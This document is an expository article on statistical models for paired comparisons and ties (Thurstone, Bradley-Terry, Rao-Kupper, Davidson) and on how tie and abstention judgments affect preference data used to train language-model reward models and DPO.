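# Ties and Abstentions in Learning from Paired Comparisons

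## How are judgments between two items turned into scores?

Paired comparison measures things that have no natural unit, such as the taste of a soup or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. A judge looks at two items at a time and names the better one, and a statistical model turns many of these answers into a score for each item. Psychologists and statisticians developed the method in the twentieth century, and its main uses included food tasting and consumer research. AI developers now use it to train and rank language models. Instead of naming a winner, a judge may find the two items equally good, which is a tie, or decline to answer, which is an abstention. The most widely used models do not allow for ties or abstentions.

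Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four variants of one food product. Tasters compared variants 1 and 2 in 140 trials and preferred variant 2 in 112 of them, a win rate of 4/5. Variant 2 also won 46 of 63 trials against variant 3 and 47 of 58 against variant 4. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4. Fitting a model means finding four scores, one for each variant, that together account for all the observed win rates and give a sensible prediction for the missing pair.

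### Thurstone's noisy impressions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that a judge who compares the same two handwriting samples twice may prefer a different one each time. He concluded that the judge's impression of each item varies around a typical value, and that the judge reports which of the two impressions is higher at that moment. He assumed that this variation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. He acknowledged that this assumption was part of how he defined the scale, which he called an "artificial construct", and not a discovery about the mind.

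In the simplest version every item has the same spread s, and the two impressions fluctuate independently. Write μ_i for the typical impression of item i. The difference between the two impressions is then normal too, with mean μ_i − μ_j and standard deviation s√2, and item i wins whenever the difference is above zero:

P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / (s√2))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. A win rate of 4/5 corresponds to z = 0.84, so the typical impressions of variants 2 and 1 are about 1.19 spreads apart (0.84 × 1.41).

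### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model puts logistic noise in place of normal noise. The logistic curve looks much like the bell curve, with slightly heavier tails, and it leads to a far simpler formula. Each item i has a positive worth λ_i, and

P(i beats j) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

An item of worth 4 beats an item of worth 1 with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. It is often handier to work with the logarithm of the worth, the score r_i, so that λ_i = exp(r_i). With d = r_i − r_j for the strength difference between the two items, the same formula reads

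P(i beats j) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where σ is the logistic function. In the example d = log 4, about 1.39. The strength difference is thus the log-odds of a win: odds of 4 to 1 on one scale are a gap of 1.39 on the other.

Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula for chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and collects more than a dozen derivations. The best known uses Luce's choice axiom, under which the probability of choosing an item from a smaller set equals its probability in the full set divided by the combined probability of everything in the smaller set. The odds of one item against another therefore stay the same whatever else is on offer. For a set of two items, the axiom gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Another derivation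 requires odds to multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 12 to 1.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be derived in a way that stays close to Thurstone. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that if each impression carries independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided curve that statisticians use to model extreme values), the difference between two impressions follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

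In practice the choice between normal and logistic noise matters little. If both models give a win rate of 4/5 for some score gap, then for twice that gap Bradley-Terry gives 16/17, or 0.941, and Thurstone's model gives 0.954. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in applications and prefers the logistic version mainly because it has more extensions.

### Fitting the scores

The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the model assigns a probability to each recorded answer. Assuming the answers are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record. The fitted scores are the ones that maximize this product. In the Bradley-Terry model, each item's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals its actual number of wins.

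Bradley's procedure for the taste test starts by giving all four variants a worth of 1/4. Each round computes a new worth for every variant by dividing its total wins by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent's term in that sum is the number of trials between the two variants divided by the sum of their current worths. The new worths are rescaled before the next round. About ten rounds are typically enough for four decimal places. The final worths for variants 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Variant 2 therefore beats variant 1 with probability 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108) = 0.83, a little more than the observed 4/5, because the worths are also fitted to the other pairs. Variants 3 and 4 were never tasted together, but the worths imply that variant 3 would win about 62% of the time.

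Only differences in score are meaningful. If both worths in the earlier example are multiplied by ten, the win probability is 40/(40 + 10), which is still 4/5. On the log scale, this amounts to adding a constant c to every score, which leaves r_i − r_j unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point by convention. Bradley makes the worths sum to one, while Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, mentions two other common choices, setting one item's score to zero or making the scores sum to zero. More data does not remove this limit. Cattelan notes that two people can give the same preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all.

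The fit can also fail. If an item wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so its estimate grows without limit. To rule this out, Hamilton and colleagues require that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

Sometimes no set of scores could have produced the data. Suppose A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three, with equal numbers of trials. All three items have the same number of wins, so the fit gives them equal scores and predicts a win rate of 1/2 for every pair instead of the observed 2/3. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases the fit, given enough data, returns the closest approximation the model family allows. They measure closeness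 by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data.

### What one comparison is worth

Some comparisons teach more than others. Fisher information measures how precisely one observation can pin down a parameter; formally, it is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the outcome, taken with respect to that parameter. For a Bradley-Terry comparison the parameter is d and the outcome behaves like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p = σ(d). The slope is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss, so the average square is

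p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A single trial provides 0.25 units of information about the gap between two items when they are evenly matched, 0.16 when one wins with probability 4/5, and about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99. Information adds up over independent trials, so the 140 tastings of variants 1 and 2 provide about 140 × 0.16 = 22.4 units. The estimated gap is 1.39, with a standard error of 1/√22.4 ≈ 0.21.

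Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, study which pairs of language-model answers are most worth sending to annotators. Comparing two answers with very different scores provides little information, just as a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's ability. The information also depends on how much the answers differ in the features the scoring model uses. They prefer pairs with a moderate gap in score and varied content.

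Choosing questions this way is a form of active learning, a kind of machine learning in which the algorithm selects the examples to be labeled. The labeler who answers the questions, typically a human annotator, is called the oracle. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a toy example in which a classifier reached 70% accuracy with labels for 30 randomly chosen points and 90% with labels for 30 points near its current decision boundary.

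Theorists compare such algorithms by their query complexity, which *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) defines as the smallest number of questions that keeps the error below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the labeler never errs, a learner can locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth by asking nine questions, each of which halves the remaining interval. A fixed grid of evenly spaced questions would need about 500.

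### From taste tests to language models

A ranking of chatbots is close to the taste test in form. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million votes, which is plenty of data to estimate one score per model. When developers train a language model on human preferences, however, the items are individual answers, and a given answer may appear in only one comparison, so they can't estimate a separate score for each one. They instead train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and computes a score, so that what it learns from one pair carries over to answers no one has judged.

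*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, is a well-known instance. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the developers broke each ranking up into pairs, from 6 to 36 of them. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss that training drives down is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

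This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry win probability, so minimizing it is the same maximum likelihood fit as before. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.39 higher than the other answer, the loss is −log(4/5), or 0.22. If it scores the preferred answer 1.39 lower, the loss is 1.61. The zero point is still arbitrary, and the InstructGPT developers shifted the rewards so that demonstrations written by their labelers averaged zero, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model toward answers with high reward.

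Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of the reinforcement learning step, which is to make the expected reward high while keeping the language model (the policy, π) close to a reference model π_ref. A constant β sets the price of drifting away. The best policy for a given reward r has a known form:

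π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalizing constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is hopelessly expensive to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

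DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The quantity inside σ is the reward margin, the strength difference that the trained model assigns to the pair. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every predicted win probability is 1/2. To reach 4/5 with β = 0.1, training has to raise the ratio π/π_ref for the preferred answer to 4¹⁰ times the ratio for the rejected one, a factor of about a million. A small change at each word is enough to do this, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Rafailov and colleagues also show that how strongly a pair affects the policy is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong order. That probability is 1/2 at the start and 1/5 once the margin reaches 1.39, and it keeps shrinking as the margin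 grows but never reaches zero.

Neither loss allows a third outcome. The two win probabilities, σ(d) and σ(−d), always sum to one, which leaves no probability for "no preference". When two answers are equally good, the model predicts that the judge will choose each of them half the time. The usual data format has no way to record a tie either, since a typical record, as Pukdee and colleagues describe it, consists of a prompt, a winner and a loser. Recent work keeps to this convention. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), for instance, codes every human answer as 0 or 1.

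Thurstone restricted his law to experiments in which the judge may not answer "equal". He also assumed that even the slightest difference between two impressions produces a verdict, though he conceded that this was "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences. Extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow a third outcome have existed since Rao and Kupper published theirs in 1967, but the losses used to train language models descend from the two-outcome version.

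## What can it mean when a judge picks neither item?

A judge may pick neither of two answers for at least six reasons. Three are claims about the answers, and three are facts about the judge.

| Reason | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value after careful comparison | Two programs pass the same tests, run equally fast and are equally easy to read | The answers |
| Both bad | Asked for the capital of Australia, one chatbot names Sydney and the other Melbourne | The answers |
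| Incomparable | Asked about a cancer diagnosis, one chatbot is thorough but cold, and the other is kind but leaves out a treatment | The answers |
| Difference too small to notice | Two summaries are identical except for one slightly clumsy phrase | The judge |
| Not competent to judge | The answers are translations into Finnish, and the judge reads no Finnish | The judge |
| Not paying attention | One answer solves the problem, the other repeats the question, and the judge clicks "tie" without reading | The judge |

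A judge may pick neither item because they lack the knowledge or skill to tell which is better, in which case another judge might be able to choose. A Finnish speaker may see at once which of two Finnish translations is better, and a good editor may notice a clumsy phrase. A verdict of "both bad" is unusual because it isn't a comparison. A judge can find two answers unacceptable and still think one is worse, and scores fitted to comparisons can't show that both failed. Two chatbots may also tie because the question was too easy to separate them.

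A single count of judges who picked neither item often mixes several of these reasons. *Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II*, a study of two toothpastes, reports that 20.8% of a local panel and 26.1% of a national panel were "nonvoters". In the national panel, they slightly outnumbered the people who preferred one particular toothpaste (25.3%). When the researchers checked the nonvoters' response sheets, they found that the children had abstained, giving no information, while the adults had reported a tie because they found no difference.

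### Differences too small to notice

The nineteenth-century psychophysicist Gustav Fechner studied the just-noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can recognize. Luce (1956) applied this idea to preference in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. He dropped the assumption, which economists usually made, that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C.

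In his example, which Suzuki (2010) reproduces in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given 401 cups that range from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't tell any cup from the next, so has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

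A semiorder is a preference relation that fits this pattern. For a finite set of items, it is equivalent to a rule with a utility u and a fixed threshold δ:

the judge prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ

Suppose the coffee drinker notices only differences of more than 20 steps. Cups 0 and 15 then seem equally good, and so do cups 15 and 30, but the drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 30. If an analyst gave tied cups the same score, all 401 cups would have the same score, even though the drinker clearly prefers the first to the last. When a judge notices only score differences larger than δ, a tie shows only that the two scores are within δ of each other.

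Preference in a semiorder is transitive even though indifference is not. If A beats B and B beats C, the utilities of A and C are more than 2δ apart, so no fourth item can be within δ of both and tie with both.

### Equal or incomparable?

With the two answers about cancer, by contrast, the judge sees the differences but can't say that either answer is better overall. We can test whether the answers are equal by improving one slightly, for instance by correcting a misspelled drug name in the thorough answer. If the two were exactly equal, the corrected version should now win, so if the judge still picks neither, they were not equal.

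The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates the small-improvement argument with Joseph Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinetist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang's version concludes that none of the three standard relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between the two. Luce published an early form of the argument for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

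A just-noticeable difference can produce the same result, however. The coffee drinker has no preference between cup 60 and cup 45. Cup 39 is 21 steps less sweet than cup 60, a noticeable improvement, yet the drinker still has no preference between cup 39 and cup 45, even though the cups differ only in sugar. A second noticeable improvement leads to cup 18, which the drinker prefers to cup 45 because it is 27 steps better. Under the threshold rule, two such improvements are always enough, because together they add more than 2δ, and the original item can be at most δ worse than the one it tied with. If a judge still picks neither after two improvements, each noticeable on its own, a fixed threshold can't be the explanation.

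Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that it can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than" and "equally as good as". On this view, one of the standard relations may hold, but it is indeterminate which. Chang thinks that very different items can be "on a par", a fourth relation that makes them comparable without making them equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity. Both sides agree that having no preference between two items is poor evidence that they deserve the same score, and for someone fitting scores this matters more than the dispute.

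### How people use a no-preference option

All of this assumes that judges say so when they have no preference. Food researchers have tested this by serving people two identical samples and asking which they prefer. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), the largest such study covered here, tested more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were potato chips and there was a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it, and the rest reported a preference between identical chips. Placing the option first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans did.

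Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, repeated the test with chips, orange juice and cookies, and a majority again stated false preferences. Inferring preferences from people's ratings of how much they liked each sample reduced the problem only slightly. The researchers attribute the false preferences to the test's set-up, which suggests to people that they ought to have a preference.

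The share of people who report a preference between identical samples also varies by kind of product, so researchers need a baseline for each, which some call an "identicality norm". Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, warn that one proposed test against such a norm raises too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

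A low tie rate is therefore weak evidence that people see a difference. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2018), 90 consumers compared classic with lightly salted chips, and a fruit drink containing 8% sugar with one containing 7%. Each person took three kinds of test. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any of them, a rate close to the one Jeon and colleagues found for identical chips. The group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink in every kind of test, but individuals often changed their answers from one test to the next.

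People may also fail to notice when someone else has switched the item they chose. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly swapped the contents of the containers, and then had them taste their "choice" again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Missing a swap doesn't prove that a shopper had no preference when choosing, but it shows that a fluent explanation is little guarantee of a preference.

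### Labels without an opinion behind them

Annotators of language-model answers may be under similar pressure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgments used to train language models are non-attitudes, answers with no genuine preference behind them. They build on the survey research of Philip Converse, who in the 1960s compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that many seemed close to random.

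Their first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. For example, one annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one like a real but unsettled view.

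These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of very similar prompts rated by the same person had scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same answer. In the other 71, the person may have liked one answer more.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

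The inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. That figure probably overstates the effect of invalid answers, because changing the pool can flip verdicts whichever half remains. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, so someone who draws careful distinctions within a theme can look inconsistent.

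Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that annotators were just careless, and reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They also consider whether a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for the problem. They respond that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that the errors in PluriHarms lean toward leniency instead of canceling out. They leave open whether filtering annotators would produce better reward models.

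Both datasets consist of ratings of single items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when the answers clearly differ in quality. Their evidence is therefore most relevant to close calls and questions about values, where a judge who has to name a winner may have no preference to report.

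### What a labeling form has to ask

A form with three buttons, for A, B and "tie", records all six reasons for picking neither item as a tie. Lack of competence is the easiest reason to separate from the others. The form can first ask whether the judge can assess the answers, and record "no" as an abstention. Some experiments with simulated teachers already record "equal" and "skip" separately.

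The form should also specify which quality to compare. The two cancer answers are hard to compare overall, but one is more thorough and the other is kinder. To identify "both bad" cases, the form needs a separate question about whether each answer is acceptable on its own.

A judge who has no preference may or may not be able to tell the items apart. The standards organization ASTM states that its standard preference test doesn't address whether people perceive two samples as different. Lam and colleagues added this question for consumers who reported no preference, and found that some could tell the samples apart and others could not. It is safer to ask this after the preference question, because asking it first may influence the preference. *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* tested fermented milk on 208 consumers and found that people tended to prefer the sample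 they had picked out as matching a reference.

Telling equality from incomparability requires the improvement test, which takes at least one more comparison per tie and so is better used on a small sample of ties than on all of them. Inattention is harder to detect, since a judge who isn't reading won't report it. Developers can look for it by repeating some pairs and by including a few pairs of identical answers, which also provide a baseline tie rate. But Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, found that removing everyone who states a preference between identical items greatly reduces the sample, and that asking judges which item they would buy, instead of which they like, can reduce the loss.

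Extra options also change how people answer. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference" instead of one, the share choosing any of them rose from about 30% to as much as 60%, even though the samples were still identical. So tie rates from different forms are not directly comparable.

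## How do the classical models give a tie a probability?

Statisticians have two main ways of giving a tie a probability. One assumes that the judge reports a tie when the perceived difference between the items is below a threshold. The other treats "no preference" as a third option with its own weight. Both add a single parameter to a model for two outcomes and make ties most likely when the items are equally strong. They differ in how quickly ties become less likely as the gap between the items grows, and in how a tie affects the estimate of that gap.

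### A threshold for noticing

In Thurstone's model, the judge always names a winner, however small the difference between the two impressions. In Glenn and David's 1960 version, the judge names a winner only if the difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise reports a tie. The threshold is fixed, as it was for the coffee drinker, but the impressions are noisy, so the same pair of cups may produce a preference one day and a tie the next.

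Rao and Kupper made the same change with logistic noise in 1967. The judge perceives the strength difference d plus some noise. Item i wins if the perceived difference is above α, item j wins if it is below −α, and anything in between is a tie:

P(i wins) = σ(d − α)

P(j wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

A win for i is thus an ordinary Bradley-Terry win in which i starts α behind, and a win for j carries the same handicap. With θ = exp(α), the formulas in terms of worths are those in Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*:

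P(i wins) = λ_i / (λ_i + θλ_j)

P(j wins) = λ_j / (θλ_i + λ_j)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(i wins) · P(j wins)

When the threshold is zero, θ is 1 and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, which has no ties. Evenly matched items tie at a rate of t = (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so when θ = 2 they tie one time in three. The threshold is then log 2, or about 0.69, the gap at which the stronger item would win two-thirds of forced choices.

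The choice between normal and logistic noise matters as little with ties as without them. Suppose one item would win 4/5 of forced choices against another, and each model's threshold is set so that equally strong items tie a third of the time. The Rao-Kupper model, which uses logistic noise, then gives the stronger item 67% wins, 22% ties and 11% losses. Glenn and David's model, which uses normal noise, gives 66%, 24% and 10%.

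### Ties as the middle of a rating scale

*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) shows that both threshold models are cases of ordinal regression, a standard method for answers that fall into ordered categories. Ordinal regression assumes that cutpoints divide a hidden continuous quantity into the categories. Here the hidden quantity is the perceived difference, and the cutpoints −α and α divide it into "j is better", "tie" and "i is better". The cutpoints are symmetric because it shouldn't matter which item the form lists first. Logistic noise gives the Rao-Kupper model and normal noise gives Glenn and David's.

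This view makes it easy to add more levels. Gerhard Tutz used the logistic version for longer scales in 1986, and Agresti applies it to an experiment from the 1950s in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. They could report a strong, moderate or mild preference for either ribbon, or none. The model for seven answers has six cutpoints, and symmetry leaves three to estimate:

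log [P(answer k or lower) / P(answer above k)] = a_k − d

where the answers run from "strongly prefer j" to "strongly prefer i". The fitted cutpoints lie 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 from zero. For two equally good ribbons, this means that 18% of secretaries would report no preference. In each direction about 10% would report a mild preference, 22% a moderate one and 8% a strong one. The secretaries evidently made little use of the mild option, and the model can accommodate this because the cutpoints need not be evenly spaced.

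The best and worst ribbons were 1.94 apart. At that gap, the model predicts that the better ribbon wins 83% of comparisons, ties 8% and loses 9%. Of the secretaries' 30 answers, 26 favored the better ribbon, three were ties and one favored the worse.

### Davidson's third option

Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It starts from Luce's choice axiom. If "no preference" is just one more option, then adding it should leave the odds between the two items alone:

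P(i wins) / P(j wins) = λ_i / λ_j

This fixes how the two items share the decisive outcomes, but not how many ties there are. For that Davidson added a second condition, which makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(tie) = ν√(P(i wins) · P(j wins))

The first condition lets us write the probability of a loss as P(i wins) · λ_j/λ_i, and the second then makes the tie probability ν · P(i wins) · √(λ_j/λ_i). The three probabilities must sum to one, which gives

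P(i wins) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_i λ_j))

P(j wins) = λ_j / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_i λ_j))

P(tie) = ν√(λ_i λ_j) / (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_i λ_j))

The probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are thus in the ratio λ_i : λ_j : ν√(λ_i λ_j). The tie rate between equally strong items is t = ν/(2 + ν), so ν = 1 again means that one comparison in three is a tie. Some papers write the tie weight as 2ν√(λ_i λ_j), so the ν they report is half as large.

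Davidson chose the geometric mean because, on the log scale, it is the midpoint of the two scores. If the tie weight were instead ν times the ordinary average, (λ_i + λ_j)/2, the tie probability would be ν/(2 + ν) for every pair, and a champion would tie with a beginner as often as with another champion. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, add that the geometric mean has the same units as the worths, so multiplying every worth by ten still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

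*Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) interprets the special case ν = 2 as two hidden Bradley-Terry contests in every comparison, between items of worth √λ_i and √λ_j. An item wins the comparison if it wins both contests, and the items tie if each wins one. Items of equal worth therefore tie half the time.

Davidson's model is also a form of ordinal regression, though of a different kind. Agresti describes a second family of models, which compares each answer with the next one along the scale instead of splitting the scale at a cutpoint. With three answers it becomes

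log [P(i wins) / P(tie)] = d/2 − log ν

log [P(tie) / P(j wins)] = d/2 + log ν

Adding the two lines shows that the log-odds of a win against a loss equal the strength difference d, as Luce's axiom requires. Half of d goes into the log-odds of a tie against a loss, and the other half goes into the log-odds of a win against a tie.

### The same items under both models

With θ = 2 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's, two items of equal worth tie with probability 1/3. If the items instead have worths 4 and 1, the Rao-Kupper model gives the stronger item a probability of 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 of winning and 1/(8 + 1) = 1/9 of losing, which leaves 2/9 for a tie. Davidson's model gives a win, a loss and a tie weights of 4, 1 and √4 = 2, so their probabilities are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7.

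The stronger item's odds of winning against losing are 6 to 1 in the Rao-Kupper model and 4 to 1 in Davidson's. The Rao-Kupper threshold turns close calls into ties, and a large share of the weaker item's wins are close calls. Without the threshold, the weaker item would win 1/5 of the time. The threshold removes nearly half of those wins but only a sixth of the stronger item's. In Davidson's model, the same proportion of each item's wins become ties, so the odds stay at the ratio of the worths.

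The difference grows as the items move apart:

| Ratio of worths | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 (win / tie / loss) | Davidson, ν = 1 (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 4 | 67% / 22% / 11% | 57% / 29% / 14% |
| 16 | 89% / 8% / 3% | 76% / 19% / 5% |
| 100 | 98% / 1.5% / 0.5% | 90% / 9% / 1% |

The pattern is easiest to see in the comparisons that the stronger item fails to win. In the Rao-Kupper model, the ratio of ties to losses is (θ² − 1) times the probability of a win, so with θ = 2 it cannot exceed 3. In Davidson's model, the ratio is ν√(λ_i/λ_j), which is 10 in the last row and keeps growing as λ_i/λ_j increases. Under Davidson's model, an overwhelmingly better item should therefore almost never lose, but should still tie occasionally.

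A worth of 4 means different things in the two models, so scores fitted with one can't be compared directly with scores fitted with the other.

### What a tie contributes to a score

In Davidson's model a tie contributes a factor ν · λ_i^½ · λ_j^½ to the numerator of the likelihood, while a win for i contributes λ_i. Multiplying over all comparisons, the exponent of λ_i is the number of wins for i plus half its ties, which we can call s_i. With T for the total number of ties and n_ij for the number of comparisons between i and j,

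likelihood = ν^T · (product of λ_i^(s_i) over items) / (product of (λ_i + λ_j + ν√(λ_i λ_j))^(n_ij) over pairs)

The outcomes enter this formula only through T and the scores s_i. These are sufficient statistics, meaning that once we know them and the number of comparisons for each pair, other details, such as which opponents an item tied with, give no more information about the worths, whatever ν is. The model therefore uses the familiar scoring rule of one point for a win and half a point for a tie. In a tournament where every pair meets equally often, the fitted worths rank the items exactly by points.

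The Rao-Kupper model lacks this property. Its tie probability is the product of the two win probabilities times θ² − 1, so a tie counts in the likelihood as a full (handicapped) win for each side. The fitted ranking depends on which opponents an item tied with, and Edwards reports Davidson's observation that this ranking sometimes disagrees with the points table even when the schedule is balanced.

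Davidson's model has its own drawback, which H. A. David pointed out. When two items are compared only with each other, the number of ties between them has no effect on the estimated gap. In Edwards's example, one player beats another 48 times and loses 24 times, with no draws, so the estimated ratio of their worths is 48/24 = 2. If the record is instead 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, the players still have 48 and 24 points, counting each draw as half a point, but the estimated ratio is 32/8 = 4. Deleting the 32 draws would leave the ratio at 4, although most people would take so many draws as a sign that the players are close.

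The Rao-Kupper model does take those draws into account. For a single pair, its estimated ratio is the geometric mean of the odds with ties counted as losses and the odds with ties counted as wins. In the example these are 32/40 = 0.8 and 64/8 = 8, so the estimate is √6.4, or about 2.5, compared with 4 without the draws.

Edwards tries to repair Davidson's model by defining the worths in terms of points instead of wins, while keeping the geometric-mean condition. But when all the parameters are fitted at once, the worths no longer agree with the points table. He therefore recommends estimating the worths first, counting a draw as half a win, and then estimating ν with the worths held fixed. Whether Davidson's model needs repair depends on what the worths are used for. Davidson's worths give the odds of winning a game that isn't drawn, and expected points can be computed from the worths and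 ν together.

### Fitting the worths and the tie parameter

Maximum likelihood works as before, with one more parameter to estimate. Each worth appears in the same formula as its opponents' worths and the tie parameter, which makes the likelihood hard to maximize directly. Hunter handles this with a general method called minorization-maximization, or MM. At each round, the algorithm replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that never exceeds it and equals it at the current estimates, so maximizing the simpler function never lowers the likelihood. Hunter builds these functions from an inequality for logarithms, which separates the worths so that the algorithm can update each one with a short formula. Davidson's model needs a second inequality to separate the two worths under the square root.

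The update for Davidson's model multiplies each item's worth by its observed score and divides by the score expected under the current parameters. The version in Edwards updates ν the same way, multiplying it by the observed number of ties and dividing by the expected number.

Suppose two items meet 70 times, with 40 wins for the first, 20 ties and 10 losses. Their scores are 50 and 20. Starting from equal worths and ν = 1, each item's expected score is 35, so the new worths are 50/35 = 1.43 and 20/35 = 0.57, a ratio of 2.5. The expected number of ties is now about 22, so ν falls to 0.92. The next round raises the ratio to 3.3. The estimates settle at a ratio of 4 and ν = 1, which reproduce the observed counts exactly.

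The update for the Rao-Kupper model counts an item's wins plus all its ties, matching how ties enter the model's likelihood, and finds θ by solving a quadratic equation. MM algorithms often need many rounds, but each round takes little computation. In Hunter's test, which fitted a related model without ties to rankings of 83 racing drivers, the MM algorithm needed about 0.2 million arithmetic operations, compared with 14 million for a version of Newton's method.

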